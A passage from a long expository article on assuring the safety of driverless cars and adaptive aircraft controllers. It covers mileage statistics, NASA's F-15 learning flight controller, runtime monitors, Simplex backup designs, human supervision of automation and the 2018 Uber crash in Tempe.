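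Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least confidence in the claim.

Suppose that before any road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the car is 100 times as safe as human drivers. The assessor only needs to show that it is at least as safe as they are. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of the probability is on a death rate just above the human one, because the car would then be less safe than human drivers, but by a margin that is hardest to detect in road testing.

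The odds that the car is safe therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Each mile without a death improves the odds slightly, because such a mile is slightly more likely if the car is safe. After *n* miles without a death, the odds have grown by a factor of about *e* raised to the power (*p* − *ε*)*n*, where *p* is the human death rate and *ε* is the rate of the safer car. The odds must grow by a factor of 19/9, or about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure.

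If the assessor is only 10% confident at the start, the odds begin at 1 to 9 and must grow 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles. The saving therefore depends on good evidence for a very strong initial belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car without using machine learning, so that engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The subsystem would have to catch nearly all the driving software's dangerous failures, and the share it catches is hard to measure.

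Once people have died, the method can also require far more driving than the RAND calculation. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers after 43 deaths would take 79 billion miles even with the strong prior, compared with about 5 billion in the RAND calculation. No amount of driving can show that the cars are more than 100 times as safe, which was the original engineering goal.

The quality of the records matters as well as the number of miles. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a runtime monitor that makes four mistakes in 50,000 decisions. If the log doesn't show which mistakes were false alarms and which were missed dangers, an assessor has to make assumptions. Salako and Muhammad found that even assumptions meant to be cautious could lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

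### Carrying miles over to a new version

Regulators in other industries already accept arguments that compare a new system with an older one. European railways, for example, have tested whether a new system is "globally at least equivalent" to the one it replaces. Zhao and colleagues quantify such arguments for cars. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim in the example above. The developer then replaces it with version B, which engineers believe is no worse.

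If they are certain of this, all of A's miles count for B, and B needs no further testing. If they are 99% sure, B must drive another 19 million miles without a death before the assessor has the same confidence in it. At Waymo's pace that would take about five weeks, so a company that released an update every four weeks could not finish testing one before the next was due. If they are 80% sure, B needs 170 million miles, more than twice as many as A drove. B needs more because A's assessment started from a strong belief in A's own design, while B's starts from a weaker belief about how B compares with A.

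If A drives far enough without a death, its record can begin to reduce confidence in B. A very long clean record suggests that A is exceptionally safe, which makes it easier for B to be less safe than A. In the worst case that the assessor's beliefs allow, the small remaining doubt is that A is exceptionally safe and B is unacceptably unsafe, and no amount of driving by A can rule that out.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, solve this by requiring a stronger belief, which they call unconditional improvement. The assessor must be, for example, 99% confident that the new version, B, is no worse than the old one, A, however safe A turns out to be. More clean miles for A then always strengthen the case for B. But however far A drives, the confidence that this method can guarantee for B before B has driven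 at all never exceeds the assessor's initial 99%.

Their clearest example of what could justify that 99% is a version B that consists of A plus an independent safety monitor. If the monitor can only add safe responses, B will fail only in situations where A would have failed too. This argument works well for a nuclear reactor that can safely shut down at any time. It is less certain for a car, because braking for a false alarm in fast traffic can cause a crash. Their other example is a repair to a known weakness, supported by an analysis of both designs that shows B to be safer. The percentage would then come from experience of how often such repairs have turned out to be harmful.

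A retrained network doesn't fit either example. Retraining may remove some failures and introduce others, so B's failures are not just a smaller set of A's. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing each version in simulation, building up libraries of regression tests, and restricting how the network learns. But they say a sound argument that every update makes the car safer is "yet to be invented, perhaps infeasible".

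A developer could also cite its earlier releases. By the formula above, it would need about 300 harmless updates in a row to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its updates do harm. It would also face the original problem again, because it would need a way to tell that each of the 300 was harmless.

Developers can limit harm while they are still uncertain how safe a car is. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes expanding a new system's operation in steps, using safe driving at each step to justify the next. Early mistakes then affect only a few cars. Sending an update to a whole fleet at once removes this protection, even if the fleet grew slowly.

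### The reply from experience

Driverless cars have now driven the kind of distance that seemed out of reach in 2016. Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015, almost always with a person ready to take over. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, passed a million miles with nobody at the wheel in January 2023, according to its paper *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023). By June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million such miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

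Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The first three columns below come from its figures. The ranges in the last column are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from its published reductions assuming the human crash rate is exact.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
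| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The interval for serious injuries is wider because it is based on only about three crashes. Human drivers would have had about 58. All three intervals are far from zero, so chance can't explain the differences, but the comparison may still be unfair.

The benchmark uses police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles on the same types of road, leaving out freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also counts every crash in which one of its cars was hit, whoever was at fault. For injuries, it raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that aren't reported to the police. The confidence intervals don't include the uncertainty in that estimate, but removing the adjustment would only lower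 the reduction from 82% to about 74%.

Other differences are harder to correct. The human mileage data don't show the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and old cars. Koopman and Widen reject "safer than a human driver" as a sufficient standard partly because there is no like-for-like human baseline.

Insurance data address part of this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison by the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, over 25.3 million miles. It reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general, and 86% and 90% fewer than people driving the latest cars. Nobody has a comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records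 how many miles they drive.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, reached a similar result. NetChoice, a technology trade group, reports that the institute found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer police-reportable ones. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that report driverless crashes to NHTSA. That method can't measure how often the cars crash, but its results agree with Waymo's finding that the largest reductions are at intersections.

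The ITF warned that a lower total may not show who gets hurt, and Koopman (2023) raises the same concern about pedestrians. Waymo's breakdown is evidence against that particular concern. Its cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from human drivers, and 9 that injured cyclists, compared with 65. The smallest reduction was in rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with 169.

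But the categories are broad, and they don't separate children from adults or one kind of situation from another. The cars' driving past stopped school buses would not have shown up in them, because a dangerous behavior can persist for a long time before it injures anyone. Koopman and Widen argue that a specific defect like this can be unreasonably dangerous even if the car is safer overall.

### What a pooled record can show

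Waymo's total combines the miles driven by every version of its software since driverless service began. The company notes that researchers do the same for automatic emergency braking, often combining several manufacturers' systems. It adds that recent miles make up most of the total, and that splitting the total by version would weaken the statistics. These are good reasons to use the combined total to judge whether the service has reduced crashes, and the record is strong evidence that it has.

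The record is also some evidence about how well Waymo develops and tests its cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* cites an earlier comparison at 7.1 million miles, in which Waymo had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The reduction was about the same at 271 million miles, after the company had expanded to new cities and changed its software and hardware. The benchmark methods changed too, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the result would be hard to explain if Waymo's releases had often made the cars much more dangerous. It gives some reason to expect similar performance from future releases, if Waymo develops and tests them in much the same way and uses them on similar roads.

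The overall injury crash rate is much less informative about the version on the road today. Suppose the latest release had been in use for four weeks and caused injury crashes at twice the usual rate. It would account for about 6% of the miles, so the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.71 per million miles. The reported reduction would fall from 82% to 81%, a change too small for anyone looking at the total to notice.

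Separate figures for each release would help, because injury crashes are common enough to count. In 3.9 million miles, average human drivers would have about 15 of them, while Waymo's cars would have two or three. A few weeks of driving could therefore show that a new version was still much safer than human drivers, but not that it was as safe as the previous version. Detecting a 20% rise in Waymo's injury crashes would take about 280 million miles, or 71 weeks, by Kalra and Paddock's formula. Waymo says that confidence in a new release has to come from its safety framework and safety case, with the crash record as a check afterwards.

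For deaths, even the pooled record is still too short. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 271 million miles would result in about three deaths. The fleet would have passed 275 million miles in early July 2026, but that distance is enough only if nobody has died. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to about 580 million. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis, because it includes freeways and country roads and counts people killed rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes.

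Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths, and it groups them with serious injuries. The large reduction in that group is encouraging, but it would be weak evidence about deaths if the few remaining crashes were unusually severe. Waymo also cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This supports the expectation of fewer deaths, but a test based on crashes that people caused can't reveal fatal mistakes that only the software would make.

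## Around 2000: aircraft controllers that learned in flight

Retrained driving software stays fixed between releases, but a controller that learns as it operates may change its parameters many times a second, leaving no fixed version to test. Safety engineers first met this problem in aircraft. From the late 1990s, NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project developed neural networks to help pilots fly damaged aircraft, and in 2006 one of these networks learned in flight on a modified F-15 fighter.

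In the early 1950s, researchers began working on controllers that adjust themselves, but interest faded after an X-15 rocket plane crashed, according to Burken, Hanson and colleagues in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*. The motivation remained, because an ordinary flight controller can tolerate only moderate changes in how the aircraft responds. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* gives the example of an aircraft that crashed in 1984 after its wings changed their sweep without a matching transfer of fuel. Nobody can list every such change in advance, so NASA wanted a controller that could respond to errors without knowing their cause.

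### What the network learned

On the test aircraft, the pilot's stick movements went to a reference model, a set of equations for how the aircraft should respond. A conventional controller calculated how to move the control surfaces to produce that response, and corrected small errors. The network added a correction when the errors were too large for the conventional controller.

The networks were very simple by today's standards. In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes describe separate networks for pitch (nose up or down), roll and yaw, each essentially a weighted sum of its inputs. Learning changed only the weights. A new weight could strengthen an existing response or create a link between two axes, such as a pitch correction whenever the aircraft rolled.

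The software updated each weight 80 times a second, using this rule:

change in *W* = −*G* × (*e* × *B* + *L* × |*e*| × *W*) × 0.0125 seconds

Here *W* is the weight, *B* is the input it multiplies, *e* is the error and *G* sets the speed of learning. The term *e* × *B* moves the weight in the direction that should reduce the error, and the term with *L* pulls the weight back towards zero. With invented values of *G* = 1, *L* = 0.1, *B* = 3 and *e* = −2, a weight that starts at zero grows by 0.075 in the first step. The two terms balance when the weight reaches 30, so it can't grow further however long the error lasts.

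The engineers set fixed limits on the network's weights and defined a "dead zone" of small errors that the network would ignore, so that it wouldn't keep adjusting a healthy aircraft. To set the size of the dead zone, they flew an undamaged aircraft through moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator and added 20% to the errors they saw.

### What the flights found

The flights simulated damage. In one series, the flight computer froze the left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that provide most of the control in pitch and roll. A pitch command then had half the expected effect and also caused a strong unwanted roll. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

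For precise formation flying, both pilots gave the undamaged aircraft a 2. With the tail surface frozen and no learning, one pilot gave it a 5 on his first attempt, but most later ratings were 3. The pilots had adapted to the damage, partly by moving the stick diagonally without realising it, which left the network little to improve. When the network was learning, the pitch response generally got better, but the ratings did not improve consistently. One pilot rated roll control 7 in two of his three tests because his corrections fell out of step with the aircraft and it rocked from side to side.

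Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the rocking to two weights. One, in the pitch network, reduced unwanted pitching but distorted the roll response. A larger weight in the roll network would have fixed the distortion, but that weight hardly changed. Even while the damaged aircraft was rocking, its roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, whose threshold had been chosen for a healthy aircraft, so the network didn't learn from them. In the same pilot's third test, the damaged aircraft responded almost identically, but the weights ended up at different values and the rocking didn't occur. Similar damage could therefore produce a good or bad controller, depending on what happened while the network was learning.

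In another series, the team made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards, small wings near the front, responded to its angle in the air. Bosworth measured the phase margin, the amount of extra lag the control loop could tolerate before becoming unstable.

| Canard setting (more negative is less stable) | Phase margin without learning | Phase margin with learning |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 47° | 47° |
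| −1.00 | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 28° | 41° |
| −1.50 | 17° | 46° |

Learning restored almost all of the lost margin, which is the programme's best evidence that it could help. But when the pilot repeated a manoeuvre at the −1.50 setting, the weights kept changing. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely, but its margin against faster oscillations shrank. The network had no measurement of this margin, so it would have begun to respond only after an oscillation had started.

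Burken and colleagues then tested a redesigned network. They had found that one of the original inputs was closely related to the error used for learning, so its weight tended to keep growing in one direction. Delays between the network's computer and the flight computer made this worse. The team removed that input, used a single dead zone for each axis and slowed the learning during aggressive manoeuvres. With the tail surface frozen in its neutral position, the average rating was 4 without learning, 5 with the original network and 3 with the new one. There were too few ratings for a firm conclusion, but the largest roll error in a turning test also fell, from about 14 degrees per second to 7.

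### Why testing before flight could not cover it

DO-178B, the guidance for aircraft software, expects software in service to behave as it did during testing. In *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues cite the argument that a learning program can meet this expectation because it is deterministic, so the same starting weights and inputs always produce the same result. The program is deterministic, but its inputs vary because no two flights have the same turbulence or stick movements. The pilot may also restart the network in mid-air, and from a different starting point it may settle on a worse solution.

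Testing every possible result of learning was impractical as well. The original F-15 design had 23 weights. Trying only ten values of each would mean testing 10²³ combinations, before varying the speed, altitude or damage. At a million simulations a second, that would take about three billion years.

Learning can also go wrong when the aircraft is flying well. Jacklin and colleagues explain that the control commands then hardly change, so the network may start to learn from sensor noise. Engineers can add small deliberate disturbances to give the network a real signal to learn from, but it is hard to verify that such fixes work.

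Jacklin and colleagues suggest a more conventional method, called gain scheduling, for conditions that engineers can predict. The engineers work out several sets of controller settings in advance, and the flight computer chooses between them according to speed and altitude. The controller can then adapt and still be tested, but the method may not work for damage that nobody foresaw.

### Checking the network as it learns

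Since engineers couldn't test every controller that the network might become, researchers at NASA and West Virginia University looked for ways to check the learning itself. One was a method of proof that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892. To show that a system settles into a desired state, an engineer finds a quantity that is zero in that state, positive everywhere else and always decreasing as the system moves. For example, if each correction leaves 80% of the previous error, the square of the error falls by 36% at every step, so the error approaches zero wherever it starts. If the controller overcorrects so that each error is 1.2 times the last, with the opposite sign, the square grows by 44% at every step and the proof fails.

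Rysdyk and Calise (2005), in *Robust Nonlinear Adaptive Flight Control for Consistent Handling Qualities*, used this kind of analysis to derive learning rules that keep a controller's behaviour within bounds. A similar proof guaranteed that the errors and weights of the F-15's network would stay bounded. But Jacklin and colleagues point out that the theory gives neither the size of the bound nor the time needed to get within it. The rocking in the 2006 flights didn't contradict the proof, because a bounded oscillation can still make an aircraft very hard to fly.

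In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues turned the method into a runtime monitor. They used four Lyapunov-like quantities to compare what an earlier F-15 network had learned with the data reaching it. In simulator data with a jammed tail surface, the quantities jumped when the failure occurred and returned to near zero about two and a half seconds later. They took longer to fall when half of an aileron, a control surface on the wing, was missing. A high value indicates that the network is still adjusting and its output deserves less trust. When the values are low, the network fits its data, but this doesn't show that the aircraft is safe, because the data could come from a faulty sensor.

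To check the data as well, Liu and colleagues used novelty detection, an early form of the out-of-distribution detection now proposed for cars. Their method finds the smallest sphere, with centre *a* and radius *R*, that contains every point *x* in a set of normal data, so that |*x* − *a*|² ≤ *R*². A mathematical transformation lets the boundary fit the data more closely than a true sphere could. After training on 800 samples from 40 seconds of normal simulated flight, the detector flagged both failures without having seen either before.

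The detector guarantees only that a flagged sample lies outside the boundary. Forty seconds of flight covers few normal manoeuvres, so a harmless one might trigger an alarm. Liu and colleagues also proposed blocking unreliable data from reaching the network. This is difficult because distance from normal flight can't by itself distinguish a broken sensor, which produces unreliable data, from a broken wing, which produces unusual data that the network needs to learn from.

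The network's output also needed checking. In *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, Gupta and Schumann used the network's weights and the data it had learned from to calculate an error bar around the output during operation. The error bar should contain the true value with 95% probability. In F-15 simulations it was much wider after a control surface jammed, and a failure close to the limit of stability produced very low confidence and large waves in the output. The 95% figure assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution, which can't be taken for granted after unforeseen damage. Jacklin and colleagues add that the tool can't show whether the network has found the best solution or only a poorer one nearby.

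### The limiter that flew

The aircraft also needed a defence that didn't depend on judging whether the network had learned well. The network ran on a single computer with no backup, and the engineers worried mainly that it might command a control surface to move rapidly to one side and stay there.

In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues first relied on a monitor that disconnected the network when the aircraft passed a fixed limit. In a simulation with the limit set at 6 g (six times the force of gravity), the monitor triggered as designed, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g.

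They kept this monitor and added a "floating limiter" that checked the network's commands before the aircraft had time to respond. The limiter allowed fast changes within a moving window. If a command kept pushing in one direction, the limiter slowed it and signalled the network to stop learning. If the push continued for a fraction of a second, the limiter returned the aircraft to conventional control. In the same simulation, the peak was about 2.3 g.

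In a few simulations, the limiter disconnected the network almost immediately, usually during the most severe failures, when a pilot might need the network most. In flight, only very aggressive pilot inputs led to safety disconnections, according to a NASA summary by Bosworth. Unlike a pilot whose aircraft has just suffered real damage, the team also had some evidence that its pilots could cope if the network disconnected, because it had flown each level of instability without learning before switching the network on.

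### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

The computer scientist Lui Sha had been developing a more general design of this kind, called Simplex. His 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes a system that switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

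For example, a fast but unverified sorting program can be used if a checker confirms that its output is in order and a slow but verified program is available as a backup. This is easy because a wrong list does no harm before the check. A vehicle can't undo a movement, so its switch has to act in advance.

Engineers first build a baseline controller simple enough to verify, then work out the recoverable region, the set of states from which the baseline can keep the vehicle safe. An unverified advanced controller, which may learn, normally operates the vehicle. At short intervals, a switch calculates the worst state the vehicle could reach before the baseline could take effect. If that state is outside the recoverable region, the baseline takes over immediately. The safety argument depends on the baseline, the switch and the model of the vehicle, not on what the advanced controller has learned.

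For example, a car might approach a stationary lorry at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The baseline controller only brakes, at 6 metres per second squared. From speed *v*, the car needs *v*²/12 metres to stop, which is 33.3 metres at this speed. The recoverable region is therefore every state in which the distance to the lorry, *d*, is at least *v*²/12.

A switch that triggered only when the car was 33.3 metres from the lorry would act too late. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car travels another 4 metres before it starts to slow, and hits the lorry at about 25 km/h.

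Suppose the switch checks the car every 0.1 seconds. If it leaves the advanced controller in charge at one check, braking can't start for another 0.3 seconds. In the worst case, the advanced controller accelerates at 3 metres per second squared throughout, so the car covers 6.1 metres, reaches 20.9 metres per second and needs another 36.4 metres to stop. The switch must therefore act whenever the lorry is less than 42.5 metres away. If the lorry is 44 metres away at one check, the advanced controller stays in charge. At a steady speed, the car is 42 metres from the lorry at the next check, so the baseline controller takes over and stops the car 4.7 metres short of it.

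The proof that the baseline works uses the function *b* = *v*²/12 − *d*, which is zero or negative throughout the recoverable region. While the car brakes, *v*²/12 and *d* both fall by *v* metres per second, so *b* stays constant. It therefore can't become positive, and the car can't hit the lorry. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues use functions of this type, which are closely related to Lyapunov functions, to find recoverable regions for more complicated systems.

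The proof depends on the brakes performing as expected. On a wet road where the car can slow at only 4 metres per second squared, the same switch would act at 42 metres and the car would hit the lorry at about 35 km/h. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that physical failures can change how a system behaves and so invalidate the original Simplex design. The F-15's network was meant for such failures. Simplex can protect a healthy vehicle from bad learning, but after damage the baseline may no longer work either. *RSimplex* proposes a version of the architecture for software and physical failures that occur together.

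Even a baseline controller that works may act too late. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, point out that existing methods for designing backup controllers don't set a deadline for correcting a dangerous course. A vehicle on a level crossing, for example, has to be clear before the train arrives.

### Certifying at run time

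Simplex gave engineers a possible way to build a learning vehicle, but a regulator would still have to approve it. In *Runtime Certification* (2008), Rushby observed that conventional certification requires the software and all the evidence for it to be in final form, while an adaptive system develops some of its behaviour in operation. He proposed basing certification on an explicit argument that connects safety goals to evidence, some of which would come from checks during operation.

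For the F-15, engineers could have shown before flight that the limiter worked as specified, but not that every command the network might learn would be safe. The limiter would therefore check the commands in flight, and a failed check would return the aircraft to conventional control. The regulator would then approve the argument, the monitor and the response. The monitor would be a small program that never changes, so engineers could develop and test it in the usual way instead of having to check 10²³ possible sets of weights.

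One objection is that not everything that matters can be measured in flight. The F-15 had no direct measurement of its stability margin, so a monitor could not simply have checked it. Another objection is that the requirements may be wrong, as Rushby found for in-flight software failures. A monitor derived from the same requirements as the software will not detect errors in them, so engineers would need to derive it from broader safety goals, such as keeping the forces on the aircraft within its structural limits.

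By the time a check fails, people are also already at risk, so the check helps only if a safe response is still available. A car can often stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying. Adding more monitors may not solve these problems. Jacklin and colleagues warn, as earlier work on redundant software did, that nobody knows how much more confidence several tools provide than one.

These objections limit the proposal more than they refute it. Evidence from operation can replace tests of learned behaviour where a monitor can detect danger early enough for a verified response to work. NASA was still interested twelve years later, when it published the contractors' report *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020).

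### Online learning since then

The design with a backup controller has spread further than online learning. Adhikary and Dey describe this two-layer design as common in modern systems that combine software with machinery, often with AI in the main controller. Recent proposals for learning in service also tend to include a test of what the system has learned before it is used.

*Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes a design for such a system for the US Navy, which wants cameras on aircraft carriers to track the deck automatically. Each image classifier has two sets of weights, one that stays fixed and one that learns. The learning set replaces the fixed set only if it meets the performance standards and the fixed set either fails them or performs worse. The operator can also require a person to approve the change. This is close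 to retraining and release, except that it happens on the ship.

So far they have tested it on images of handwritten digits, which they gradually rotated to imitate a changing world. A classifier trained on digits rotated by up to 10 degrees was right every time at 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% of the time at 90 to 120 degrees. Retraining kept accuracy higher when the images changed slowly, but made no significant difference when they changed quickly.

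The F-15 could compare its actual response with the reference model 80 times a second, so it always had an error to learn from. The Navy system has no comparable measure of error, because the images it receives in service have no labels. Goodman and colleagues therefore could not measure accuracy directly and used confidence scores instead. A car's pedestrian detector also works without labels on the road. If it mistakes a person for a signpost, it has no correct answer to compare with its own, and a detector that learned from its own answers could reinforce the mistake.

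## From 2009: people as supervisors of automated driving

A pedestrian detector can't detect its own mistakes, so developers put a person in the driving seat to catch them. Google began testing self-driving cars this way in 2009, with a trained employee ready to take over. From 2015, Tesla gave a similar job to its customers, who watched the road while its level 2 system, Autopilot, steered and kept a distance from other cars.

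### Why watching is harder than driving

Factories and power stations had faced this problem decades earlier. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator must then watch a machine that rarely fails and take over when it does.

Research on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep watching something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. A road is busier than a control panel, but the events that matter to a supervisor may be just as rare. If a car needs its supervisor to intervene once every 10,000 miles and averages 25 mph, the supervisor waits an average of 400 hours between interventions.

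Taking over is also difficult because skills fade without practice. Bainbridge noted that an operator who has only been monitoring also lacks a feel for what the process is doing. Operators of manual plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel. A driver who looks up from a phone has a few seconds to work out where the other cars are and what her own car is about to do. Something has probably already gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual.

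Bainbridge thought that an automatic alarm should do the monitoring, but she asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working. She concluded that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers shouldn't build the process if they couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

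### Experiments on attention and takeover

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how long drivers take to resume control when there is no emergency. They put 26 people in a simulated car travelling at 70 mph and asked them at intervals to take over. The median time was 4.6 seconds when the drivers had nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds, or about 190 metres of travel, when they were reading. The slowest response took almost 26 seconds.

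A meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, found that drivers took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when holding a device such as a phone. But most of this research measures the response to an alert, and the driver of a level 2 car may get no alert because the software may not have detected the danger.

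*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested that case. Drivers spent 30 minutes on a test track supervising a car that steered and braked almost perfectly. The vehicle ahead then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a large bag in the road, and the test car did not respond. Although the drivers had been told about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, 21 of 76 hit the object while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it. This is a serious problem for systems that check only where drivers are looking or whether they are holding the wheel.

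Drivers also adapt to the checks. In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 14 people who had never used Autopilot each drove a 2020 Tesla for a month. They covered about 12,000 miles with the system on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. As they learned how the warnings worked, they looked away or did other things more often in the seconds around each one. A quick nudge of the wheel was enough to clear a warning. The sample is too small to represent all owners, but the study shows that a driver can comply with every warning and still pay little attention.

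### Tempe, 18 March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's automated driving system, and an operator sat alone at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

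| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 mph | The operator looks down towards her phone. |
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects the pedestrian. The software classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | The software classifies her as an unknown object and predicts that she will stay still. |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | It classifies her as a vehicle, again standing still. |
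| 3.9 | 45 mph | It predicts that this "vehicle" will continue along the lane to the left of the car. |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object. |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | It changes to a bicycle standing still, and a tenth of a second later to one travelling along the left lane. |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | It changes to an unknown object partly in the car's lane. The software plans to steer around it. |
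| 1.2 | 43 mph | It changes to a bicycle directly in the car's path. Steering around it is no longer possible, and the software suppresses braking for one second. |
| About 1 | 43 mph | The operator looks up. |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | The suppression ends. An alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator turns the wheel, which disengages the system. |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

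The sensors had detected the pedestrian early enough, but the software failed to predict her path. Whenever it changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's previous positions, which in her case would have shown that she was crossing. It then predicted her path from how the new type of object usually moves, such as a vehicle staying in its lane. The software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators for this and they encountered it routinely.

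Uber had added the one-second suppression because false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. It applied when avoiding a crash would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. If the crash was still unavoidable within those limits after the second had passed, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gently, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe. If the car had reached 7 metres per second squared as soon as the software recognised the emergency, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 18 mph instead of 39.

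### What Uber had left to the operator

Uber relied on the operator to make up for these limits, but it had also removed other safeguards. The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed perfect sensors, but in closed-course tests by another organisation, the standard car also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly.

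Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried a second person who recorded how the system behaved. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave the job to the driver, which allowed the company to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that this change increased the demands on the driver and removed someone who might have noticed a hazard, or noticed that she wasn't watching.

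A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The recordings showed that she had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds continuously. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the company's cars had covered it about 50,000 times.

NTSB linked the operator's distraction to automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated system poorly, typically because it seldom fails. The fewer failures an operator sees, the less likely they are to detect the next one. The agency named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the agency blamed on an inadequate safety culture. It also cited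 the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

An attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash or reduced its severity. Such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond, according to the NTSB. That is enough for someone already watching, but it is less than the median takeover time in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator. An operator relying on an alert might therefore have been too late even if the software had given one several seconds earlier.

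When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and limited the speed to 25 mph. It left Volvo's emergency braking on and stopped suppressing emergency braking in its own system. A new camera system alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. The software now kept an object's history when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the updated software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

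### What trained operators can achieve

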